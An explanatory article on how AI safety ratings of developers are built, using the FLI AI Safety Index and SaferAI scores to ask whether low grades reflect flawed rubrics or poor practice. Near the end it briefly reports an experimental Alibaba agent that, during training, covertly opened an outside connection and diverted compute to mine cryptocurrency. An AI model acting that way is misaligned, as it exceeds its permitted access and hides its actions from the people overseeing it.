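# Judging whether a poor AI safety rating shows a flawed rubric or poor safety practice

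## What are AI safety ratings, and how have leading developers scored?

An AI safety rating is a published grade or score for how safely a company develops and releases AI models. Since 2023, nonprofits, university researchers and at least one private individual have rated the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, mostly using documents the companies publish. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta appear in nearly every rating, alongside other firms from the United States, China and Europe.

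Almost all leading AI developers score badly on safety. In July 2026 Anthropic came first of nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and three developers failed. Perhaps even the best developer takes too few precautions for the technology it builds, or perhaps the index is badly designed and would give even a careful company low marks. Both could be true, and the grades alone can't settle the question. Mistral, the French developer in last place, said that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

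### How a rating turns evidence into a grade

Every AI safety rating uses a rubric, which is the set of indicators, scoring rules and weights for turning evidence into a grade. The rater is the organisation that publishes the rating, and its graders are the people who assign the scores. An indicator is one item on the rubric, such as whether a developer publishes a whistleblowing policy. A scoring rule sets how much credit a given piece of evidence receives, and a weight sets how much an indicator counts towards the composite score, the single number or grade that combines many indicators.

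SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, publishes its rubric in enough detail to follow a score from start to finish. It rates safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models. One indicator is whether a framework defines a risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept, for every kind of risk it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) allows the tolerance to be either a described scenario or a number, such as a count of deaths for biological risks. The grader picks one of seven marks from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for firm wording such as "we will" than for tentative wording such as "we may consider". A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one that covers it moderately well with important gaps gets 50%, and only exemplary treatment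 gets 100%.

SaferAI then takes weighted averages of these marks to reach a score on each of four dimensions:

- risk identification, which covers how the developer finds and models risks
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers tolerances and the thresholds that trigger action
- risk treatment, which covers the safeguards themselves
- risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

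The four dimensions count equally. Anthropic's 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% therefore average to an overall score of 34%.

Developers with the same average score can have different strengths and weaknesses. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall, but xAI scores 22% for risk identification and only 5% for risk treatment. NVIDIA scores 14% for each of those, and its highest score is 23%, for governance.

### The AI Safety Index

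The Future of Life Institute, or FLI, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from transformative technologies, AI above all. Axios noted that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. FLI presents the index as an independent assessment of how responsibly the leading companies develop and deploy advanced AI, which makes it the broadest in its claims of the ratings still in production. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

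- **Risk Assessment** (6 indicators): tests that the developer has carried out on its current models, including tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders before release.
- **Current Harms** (9): results on public safety benchmarks, together with watermarking, user privacy, protection of safeguards against tampering, the handling of safety incidents, and military use.
- **Safety Frameworks** (4): the content of the developer's published framework, judged on an indicator set that SaferAI developed.
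- **Existential Safety** (4): strategy, monitoring and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and Accountability** (4): the company's legal structure, and three indicators on whistleblowing.
- **Information Sharing** (10): openness about how models should behave, incident reporting, voluntary commitments, and the company's stance on AI safety laws.

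FLI staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: technical reports for new models, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, benchmark results and news coverage. To fill gaps, FLI also emailed the developers a 35-question survey on topics such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Answering the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators.

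Staff sorted this evidence into grading sheets and gave them to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The sheets also summarised the relevant laws and codes in the European Union, several US states and China. The Future of Life Institute supplied these summaries as background and told graders to rely on their own judgement.

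The experts give each developer one letter grade per domain rather than scoring the 37 indicators separately. Each expert reads the evidence for a domain and decides how much weight each indicator deserves. Not every expert grades every domain. FLI averages the experts' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score, so Existential Safety, with four indicators, counts as much as Information Sharing, with ten. The grading scales set absolute standards, so all nine developers could in principle earn an A. FLI keeps the individual experts' grades confidential.

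The Summer 2026 edition gave these results:

| Developer | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C | 2.01 |
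| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.33 |

The letters follow the US grade-point system. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0, and a plus or minus changes the value by 0.3. FLI appears to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ despite being 0.04 short of a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C despite being 0.02 short of the C+ it held in the previous edition.

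Eighteen of the 54 domain grades are Fs, and the highest is Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing. Six of the nine developers fail Existential Safety, the weakest domain. The institute says in its written findings that no company scores above a C- there, but its table shows no grade above a D+. The institute also ranks some developers that have the same grade. Three have a C+ for Risk Assessment, and it places OpenAI first among them for its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers.

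This was the fourth edition, after one in 2024 and two in 2025. It was still the edition listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page on 2 December 2026.

### Other ratings of developers

SaferAI considers far less evidence than FLI. Its graders look only at companies' safety frameworks and leave out research papers, test results and any practice a company hasn't committed to in its framework. Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for this limit: a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once, and large companies publish so much that a wider search could favour them. The 65 criteria come from a risk-management model that draws on nuclear power, aviation and finance, and Stelling and colleagues describe the result as an aspirational benchmark. Two SaferAI researchers assigned the first scores, and two more checked them for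 consistency.

The study covers the 12 companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in 2024. It includes firms that FLI does not grade, such as Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It excludes Mistral, which had promised a framework but not published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never made the promise. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of one of the 12, the Emirati company G42. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The study also calculates a peer ceiling of 51%, the score a developer would get by adopting the best practice found at any rated developer on each indicator.

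These figures describe frameworks as they stood in 2025. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI had scored. SaferAI also keeps its ratings on a website, which it last updated in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The first edition of the ratings, in October 2024, drew on a wider range of public documents and used a scale from 0 to 5. TIME reported at the time that Anthropic scored highest of the six companies, with 2.2, and xAI scored lowest, with 0.

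The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes from a team led from Stanford University, with members at Berkeley, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The index is meant to measure how much their developers disclose, not how safely they work. Some of its 100 indicators would fit on a safety rubric, such as whether a developer discloses its risk thresholds, external tests and whistleblower protections. Others, such as water use in training or payments for licensed data, have little to do with preventing accidents or misuse.

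*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. The researchers asked companies to submit transparency reports, and gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 companies they scored, including Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped with the search, and a member of the team checked everything they found. The researchers graded the disclosures and then discussed them with the companies. The average score in the 2025 edition, the third, was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

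One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, produced AI Lab Watch. He says he worries that powerful future AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The project used public information to score seven companies on actions they could take to improve safety. Stein-Perlman (2025) grouped the criteria into categories and weighted both criteria and categories by how much they currently matter for safety and how informative the available evidence is. The scores were also low. In the July 2025 version, Google DeepMind had the highest score for planning, at 26%, while four of the seven companies scored 0% in that category. Stelling and colleagues report overall scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta.

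Stein-Perlman had little confidence in the total scores. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that launched the rebuilt site, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information, but defended the numbers in the comments as much better than nothing. In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced an end to the site's maintenance, so its scores don't reflect what developers have done since.

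FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence on safety frameworks, and it takes part of its record of developers' safety research from AI Lab Watch. FLI's experts still assign their own grades.

Some safety scores rate models rather than the companies that develop them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index, launched on 1 December 2026, of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes, among other things, how often models give in to users who try to trick them into helping with chemical or biological weapons. These tests examine models directly, but they cannot show whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a dangerous release, or whether employees can safely report problems. Ratings of developers are meant to cover those matters.

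### Who relies on the ratings

Developers are among the closest readers of these ratings. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half of the companies had taken part in the latest round. The Stanford team has firmer evidence of its influence. Wan and colleagues write that companies set up internal processes to prepare their reports for the 2024 edition, and that each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators.

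The same team says lawmakers also drew on the 2023 transparency index for the European Union's disclosure rules for general-purpose AI and for a bill in the US Congress. SaferAI scores safety frameworks, which a California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues expect regulators to use such scores to find gaps in the law, and investors to use them to gauge their exposure to AI risks. They also list campaign groups and businesses that build on a developer's models as likely users. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME in 2024 that the ratings were meant to "fill a hole" until governments make their own assessments.

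Most other people learn of the ratings from the press, usually as a ranking or a one-line verdict. Semafor reported SaferAI's verdict under the headline *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which equates a low score with poor practice.

Treating a poor rating as evidence of poor safety practice can cause harm if the rubric is flawed. A hospital choosing between two model suppliers might reject the more careful one because the other writes fuller policies. Legislators might copy the rubric into law, and developers would then move safety staff onto paperwork that protects nobody. It is also a mistake to blame the rubric for a bad grade when the developer's practice really is poor. A hospital that does so takes on a risk it was warned about, and the developer escapes one of the few outside pressures to improve.

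That pressure already appears weak. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, traced what companies did after outside evaluators reported problems with their models. These reports covered tests of models, while ratings cover developers, but both depend on companies choosing to act. For 154 of the 179 findings that met the paper's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response.

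## What would make a safety rubric invalid?

Psychologists use the term "construct" for an attribute they want to measure but can't observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. In an AI safety rating, the construct is how safely a developer works. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. A rubric is invalid for measuring safe practice if its scores depend mostly on something else, or if it leaves out too much of what safe practice involves.

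These ideas apply to companies as well as people. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) extends them to any score that summarises consistent behaviour, including scores for groups and institutions.

### When a grade contradicts expectation

The American psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give three possible explanations for a result that contradicts a prediction. Suppose an analyst expects a developer with a large safety team to score well, and the developer gets a D. The explanations would be:

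- The rubric doesn't measure how safely the developer works.
- The analyst's theory is wrong, because a large safety team doesn't make a company safe.
- The study went wrong, for instance because the rater's staff missed the documents that describe the team's work.

The developer gets a D in all three cases, so the analyst can't tell from the grade which one applies. To find out, the analyst could search for the missing documents or check whether the safety team has the power to delay a release.

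The weight a surprising score deserves also depends on the test's record. Psychologists first trusted intelligence tests because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955 the tests had so much evidence behind them that a disagreement no longer counted against them. If three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would keep the score and ask what had held back the child's schoolwork or distorted the teachers' views. AI safety ratings have no such record, since the first AI Safety Index came out only in 2024. When one of its grades conflicts with an informed person's opinion of a developer, there is no strong reason to trust one over the other.

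Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on a test when people use it. Until evidence supports the test, they would let people use it to find ideas to check by other means, but not to settle a final decision. A hospital that followed this advice would treat a supplier's F for governance as a reason to ask it hard questions about governance. A developer that calls a rubric flawed needs evidence too, because a lack of proof that the rubric works doesn't prove that it fails.

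Evidence can settle whether a rubric is valid only among people who mean the same thing by the construct it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes hidden hostility. A study that persuades one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the other that it doesn't. Mistral's complaint that FLI penalises open-source work may partly be a dispute of this sort. Someone who thinks open release makes a model safer because outsiders can inspect it means something different by safety from someone who thinks open release puts safeguards beyond the developer's control.

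### Bias and error in a score

A simple equation separates the things that can produce a grade:

observed score = true practice + systematic bias + random error

True practice is the score that a perfect measure would give. Systematic bias is any distortion that recurs each time the rater applies the same rubric to the same developer. Random error changes from one grading to the next, for instance because one grader misses a document that another would notice.

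In this invented example, two developers get the same score on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True practice | 70 | 35 |
| Systematic bias | −22 | +6 |
| Random error | −3 | +4 |
| Observed score | 45 | 45 |

Two developers both score 45 on a safety rubric. Developer A takes good precautions but keeps many of them confidential, and the rubric gives no credit for anything unpublished. Developer B takes few precautions, but it writes impressive policies and happened to get generous graders. Anyone who saw only the scores would think the companies equally safe. Each score combines the developer's actual safety practice, the rubric's bias and the graders' error, and a reader can't separate the three from the total alone.

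Adding graders reduces random error but not bias. As long as graders make their mistakes independently, four times as many graders will halve the typical random error in their average. If many panels graded both companies and the rater averaged the results, the random errors would cancel out, but Developer A would still get 48 and Developer B 41, a gap of 7 points when the real gap is 35.

A score can therefore be wrong even if it is reliable, meaning that it would stay much the same with other graders or on another occasion. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes this problem in tests of AI agents that deal with simulated customers. The simulated customers behave differently from real ones, so graders who watch the same conversations can agree perfectly on a misleading result. FLI's experts could have a similar problem because they all work from grading sheets that FLI's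 staff prepared. If the staff missed a safeguard, every expert might mark the developer down for lacking it.

A rubric can also be biased equally against every developer. If it scored them all 20 points too low, their order would stay the same and the ranking could still be useful. But a reader who concluded from the low scores that the whole industry was careless would be relying on that error.

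### What a rubric leaves out and what it wrongly lets in

Messick identifies two main threats to construct validity and says both occur in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means the rubric leaves out part of what it claims to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct.

Public AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for models, are an example of underrepresentation. Caban reports on an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by a list of capabilities based on the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned how reliably they perform. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. A safety score built only from these benchmarks would miss loss of control over AI, so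 a developer's precautions against it would not affect the score.

HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, has the opposite fault. A quarter of its 400 items ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) argues that the result on these items depends mostly on what the model memorised in training. Two models equally ready to refuse a dangerous request could then get different scores because one had memorised more books.

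Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a subject test whose wording is so hard that poor readers get low marks on material they know. A rater who reads only English would cause a similar problem for Chinese developers. Irrelevant easiness arises when something other than the construct helps a candidate answer correctly. For example, a developer might learn which phrases earn credit and add them to its policies without changing its practices.

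Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching improves both a pupil's test score and schoolwork, the rise in the score is genuine, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure. The same check applies to the safety framework that SaferAI helped G42 write. Whether G42 deserves any credit it gained from this help depends on whether the company now handles risk better or only has a better document.

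People can reasonably disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Messick points out that skill in explaining mathematics looks irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, whether an AI developer publishes its safety test results doesn't directly show how carefully it ran the tests, but it is relevant if the rating is also meant to measure public accountability.

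Harm to the rated company doesn't make a rubric invalid either. Messick distinguishes harm caused by a flaw in the test from harm caused by an accurate result. A developer can fault the rubric if it lost a contract because the rubric ignored its best safeguards, but not if it lost the contract because its safeguards are weak. In the second case, people may still argue about whether the buyer acted fairly.

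### Whether the attribute exists

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set a stricter standard. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation between the scores and the attribute is not enough.

A rubric that counted the pages of safety documents a company has published would be an invalid measure of safe practice, because a company that doubled its precautions without writing about them would get the same score. Page counts might well rise and fall with safe practice, since large companies may both publish more pages and employ more safety staff. That would make them a fair way to guess which companies are safer, until companies learned that long documents earn high grades.

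Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the process by which an attribute affects a score. For the AI Safety Index, that means tracing how an improvement at a company reaches its grade. Suppose a developer tests a model more thoroughly and describes the tests in a technical report. FLI's staff must then find the report and copy the relevant part into a grading sheet, and an expert must raise the grade. If any of these steps fails, the improvement has no effect on the score.

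The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to check, because "how safely a developer works" may be a label for many unrelated habits. Stewart and colleagues examined a similar doubt about HarmBench by asking whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain how 81 AI models did on 398 of its items. They fitted statistical models to four-fifths of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best statistical model with a single tendency had a prediction error of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 in one with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests set inside a longer scenario, and copyright items.

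Copyright items were only part of the cause. When the researchers removed them, separate abilities for direct and scenario requests still predicted better than a single ability, with an error of 0.278 versus 0.293, though the difference was much smaller than before. After matching on overall refusal ability, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still performed differently on 13 items. That number fell to one when the researchers scored the three kinds of item separately.

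These results are good evidence that HarmBench's single score mixes several behaviours. The comparison between developers is weaker evidence because it covers 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from one company tend to share training methods. A comparable analysis of the AI Safety Index isn't possible because the index covers only nine developers and has no scores for individual indicators.

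### Traits and indexes

Only some kinds of measure require a single attribute to exist. A reflective measure treats its items as signs of one underlying attribute. A questionnaire on dominance, for example, asks about many situations because a dominant person should tend to take charge in most of them. A formative measure, or index, adds up separate parts. An inspector might rate a building's fire protection by adding points for alarms, sprinklers and exits, without assuming that one hidden quality of the building produces all three.

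Low correlations between items count against a reflective measure, which assumes that one trait drives all the items. Under that assumption, each item's score is the trait multiplied by a loading (how strongly the item responds to the trait), plus error. If scores are standardised and errors are unrelated, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings, so two items with loadings of 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.49. If the correlation is close to zero, at least one of the items barely responds to the trait and doesn't belong in the measure.

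An index is a weighted sum of its parts, which need not rise and fall together. For example, buildings with good alarms may or may not have good exits. If an inspector dropped exits because they didn't correlate with alarms, the index would be more consistent but would no longer measure whether people could get out. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high consistency between items can lower validity, and that correlations support a test only if the theory of the construct calls for them.

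Most safety ratings of developers look like indexes. Tests for biological weapons capability and protection for whistleblowers are both worth having, but a company could easily have one without the other. Showing that such indicators are unrelated therefore doesn't show that the rubric is flawed. It would be a valid objection to reading the overall grade as a measure of one trait, such as a company's safety culture.

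High correlations don't prove there is such a trait. In FLI's Summer 2026 table, Anthropic has the highest or joint highest grade in all six domains, and Mistral has the lowest or joint lowest. A difference in safety culture between the two companies would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in money and staff, or graders whose opinion of a company in one domain affects their grades in the next.

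Even if a trait explains differences between developers, it may not explain changes within one of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a trait can account for differences between people without being a cause inside any one of them. Similarly, safety culture might explain why one developer outscores another, yet a developer that improved its culture might see only a few of its marks rise.

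Raters who publish an index have to defend it instead by arguing that it covers the right parts and combines them sensibly. Messick says the scoring should match the way the parts actually work together. An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which suits some constructs better than others. If a single missing safeguard could lead to disaster, a minimum standard in every area might describe a company's safety better than an average.

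Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, recommend separate reports on what a model can do, how safely it behaves and how much its developer discloses, rather than one combined score. They base this advice on an audit of only ten models, which they call exploratory. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can rank models by overall safety well enough for some purposes, but they do not accept that it can show which of two models is safer in a particular respect.

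### From a score to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane divides the use of a score into a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the chain with tests of doctors and nurses on simulated patients. An examiner watches a trainee perform a procedure and gives a mark. The marks combine into a total, which should reflect the trainee's skill across the whole test. The total should then predict how the trainee will treat real patients, and that prediction should be a sound basis for deciding whether the trainee may practise. The same chain applies to a safety rating:

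| Inference | What the reader assumes | How it can fail | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Each mark captures what the evidence shows | A grader rewards confident wording | Clear scoring rules and trained graders |
| Generalisation | Other suitable indicators and graders would give a similar total | The rubric has too few indicators on an important subject | A systematic choice of indicators, and agreement between graders |
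| Extrapolation | The total reflects what the developer does in practice | A careless company publishes policies that it ignores | Agreement with inspections or incident records |
| Decision | The developer's practice is a good reason to act | A buyer rejects a supplier over a weakness that doesn't affect the buyer | Better outcomes for people who relied on the ratings |

*The interpretation-use argument* notes that Kane offered the four inferences as examples, not as a checklist. Different claims need different inferences. The claim "This developer publishes little about safety" needs only scoring and generalisation. Anyone who doubts it can search for the documents again, re-mark them, and ask whether the rubric covers the subjects a developer ought to publish on.

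Concluding that "this developer is unsafe" also requires extrapolation. Someone has to show that the company does little in private too, perhaps by inspecting it, interviewing its staff or examining its record of incidents. Reading its public documents carefully cannot replace this evidence. To conclude that "our hospital should choose another supplier", the hospital must also know that the other supplier is safer for the hospital's purposes.

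A rubric can be valid for one interpretation of its scores and invalid for another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Borsboom and colleagues disagree and treat validity as a property of the test, but they still define it in terms of measuring a particular attribute. On either view, a rubric could measure disclosure well and safety badly.

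A test can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, whose results are consistent and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer and the results lead to unnecessary biopsies. It remains useful for monitoring men already treated for prostate cancer. Cook and Hatala add that the evidence for a test should be stronger when a wrong decision would do more harm. A journalist deciding which company to question can therefore rely on a rougher safety rating than a legislator who plans to write the rubric into law.

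Small weaknesses along the chain can also combine into a large one. In Caban's example, a testing process loses 30% of the valid signal at one stage, 20% at the next and 25% at the last, which leaves 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a rough guide, not a proven law, and it assumes the losses are independent. The calculation still shows why a rater can't defend a rating by pointing to its strongest stage.

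### Rival explanations of a low grade

A developer's low grade has at least six possible explanations, and several can be true at once:

- **Wrong indicators:** the rubric leaves out precautions that matter, or rewards things that have little to do with safety.
- **Silence:** the developer takes precautions but doesn't publish them, and the rater treats missing evidence as missing practice.
- **Graders or weights:** other qualified graders, or another reasonable way of weighting the indicators, would have produced a better grade.
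- **An unreachable standard:** the rubric demands more than any developer could achieve at present, so even a careful company gets low marks.
- **A changed rubric:** the developer's grade fell because the rater altered the indicators or scoring rules between editions, while the company's practice stayed the same.
- **Poor practice:** the developer takes too few precautions, and the low grade is correct.

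## Do the indicators measure safe practice?

A careful developer can still get a bad grade if the rubric asks about the wrong things. The AI Safety Index is a good place to look for this problem because the Future of Life Institute publishes a definition of each of its 37 indicators. They fall into five groups:

| Kind of indicator | What it covers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Four sets of benchmark results; major safety incidents and the company's response | 5 |
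| Implemented practices | Tests for dangerous capabilities; trials of whether AI helps people do harm; independent review of tests; outside testing before release; rewards for finding flaws; protection of safeguards against tampering; watermarking; user privacy; military use; internal monitoring; safety research; support for outside research; treatment of employees who raise concerns | 13 |
| Written commitments | Four parts of the safety framework; strategy for existential safety; legal structure; quality of the whistleblowing policy; signing the EU code of practice; signing the Seoul commitments | 9 |
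| Disclosures | How the company draws out a model's dangerous capabilities in tests; publication of the whistleblowing policy; the standing instructions given to models; specifications of intended behaviour; a G7 transparency report; incident reporting; answering FLI's survey | 7 |
| Public positions | Endorsing a statement on superintelligence; leaders' warnings about extreme risks; stance on AI safety laws | 3 |

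Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, safety research is a practice, but FLI credits only research it can find in public. Even if one or two indicators were moved, about half of the rubric would still cover what developers do and what has happened, and half would cover what they write, reveal or say.

The balance is similar after accounting for the equal weight of the six domains. If the experts also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, practices would make up 38% of the overall score, commitments 33%, disclosures 15%, outcomes 9% and public positions 5%. The experts choose these weights themselves, so the real shares are unknown.

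Commitments deserve some credit because employees and courts can hold a company to a written promise. They are weaker evidence than practice, since companies can withdraw or ignore them. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, and it calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The index needs to measure both commitments and practice. For example, FLI's experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

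### Credit for answering FLI's survey and endorsing its statement

The survey indicator records whether a developer answered FLI's questions. Answering arguably counts as safety practice, because the survey covers matters that companies rarely publish and honest answers can be unflattering. OpenAI said that it had formal plans for responding to AI safety incidents and could quickly withdraw a model update worldwide, but that no written policy required it to notify any outside body of an incident. Such answers help outsiders find weaknesses.

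The argument against this indicator is that returning a questionnaire doesn't make anyone safer. The answers already serve as evidence for other indicators, so a developer that doesn't reply can lose marks twice, once for the missing evidence and once for not replying. A company might also ignore a nonprofit's survey while cooperating fully with government inspectors. xAI answered earlier surveys but not the 2026 one, and could have lost credit on this indicator without changing its safety precautions.

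The effect on scores is small, but it could change a grade. With equal weights, raising one of the ten Information Sharing indicators from no credit to an A would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That would lift xAI from 0.65 to about 0.72, just above the 0.7 that a D- is worth. FLI could avoid this by using the answers as evidence without giving credit for the reply itself.

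The other indicator concerns an open letter of October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and asked readers of its newsletter to sign it. The indicator's definition describes a broad coalition of signatories but doesn't mention FLI's role. Particle News' *700 leaders urge immediate halt to building superintelligent AI* lists Stuart Russell, one of the index's seven graders, among the signatories.

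FLI argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, especially when its leaders sign. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could escape human control has reason to care whether a developer would stop before building it. On that view, good testing and a sound whistleblowing policy would not make up for a plan to build something uncontrollable.

But the indicator rewards agreement with one policy proposal, which comes from the organisation doing the rating. A company could oppose a ban because it thinks less careful rivals would evade it, and still take every available precaution with its own models. It could also favour restraint in another form. FLI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both support having the option to slow or pause development if other leading companies do the same, yet no leader of either company signed the letter.

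The signatures are also weak evidence of safe practice. Z.ai is the only developer whose chief executive signed, and it failed Risk Assessment, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI signed, but an employee's signature doesn't bind the company. This indicator measures a political position, so it would be better to report it separately from the safety grade.

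### What the index leaves out

FLI chose indicators for which it could find evidence that distinguished one company from another. It acknowledges that this leaves out important practices, such as spending on security to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Companies rarely disclose this spending, so FLI instead looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. But a developer could thoroughly test whether its model can break into other people's computers while leaving its own computers poorly defended. The indicators on safety frameworks do cover promises about security, but FLI can't check whether companies keep them.

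FLI also says that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. The indicator on whistleblower treatment measures part of that culture, mainly when a dispute becomes public. It would miss engineers routinely reporting mistakes and managers delaying launches to fix them if nobody outside the company heard about it.

Another gap is companies' internal use of models before release. The indicator on dangerous capabilities covers only tests for public releases, because companies disclose too little about internal use. Yet FLI's own evidence includes an incident during training, in which an experimental Alibaba agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mine cryptocurrency. The alarm came from the company's firewall rather than from the researchers training the agent.

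These omissions could make a grade too low or too high. A developer with excellent but confidential security gets less credit than it deserves. But FLI thinks its Current Harms domain understates the harm AI does, because benchmarks don't capture effects such as users' loss of independent judgement, concentration of power and environmental damage. The omissions therefore don't justify raising every grade.

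### Does the index suit open models?

eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP the index's framework doesn't suit the way it develops models. Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. FLI's Max Tegmark answered that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and received no reply to its survey.

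Mistral's objection would be strong if most indicators assumed that a developer keeps its model on its own servers. Few of them do:

| Treatment of open models | Indicators | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Counts open release against the developer | Protection of safeguards against tampering | 1 |
| Partly assumes that the developer runs the model | Watermarking; incidents and response; military use; treatment of risks in the safety framework; standing instructions; incident reporting | 6 |
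| Has one part that favours open models and one that assumes a hosted service | User privacy | 1 |
| Applies to open and closed models alike | All the others | 29 |

The tampering indicator gives more credit to developers that keep their weights secret, because people with the weights can train a model to ignore its safeguards. An open developer could earn credit with safeguards that survive such training, but FLI found none at any of the companies that publish weights. The penalty reflects a real risk, so it is not an obvious flaw in the rubric. Publishing weights does earn credit under user privacy, because customers can run the model without sending their data to anyone.

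The six indicators in the second row fit open models less well. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall the copies, see how people use them, or stop users from removing a watermark. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse of their models partly because they can see what their users do. But Mistral also runs a chatbot and sells access to its models over the internet, so it could meet many of these requirements for its own services.

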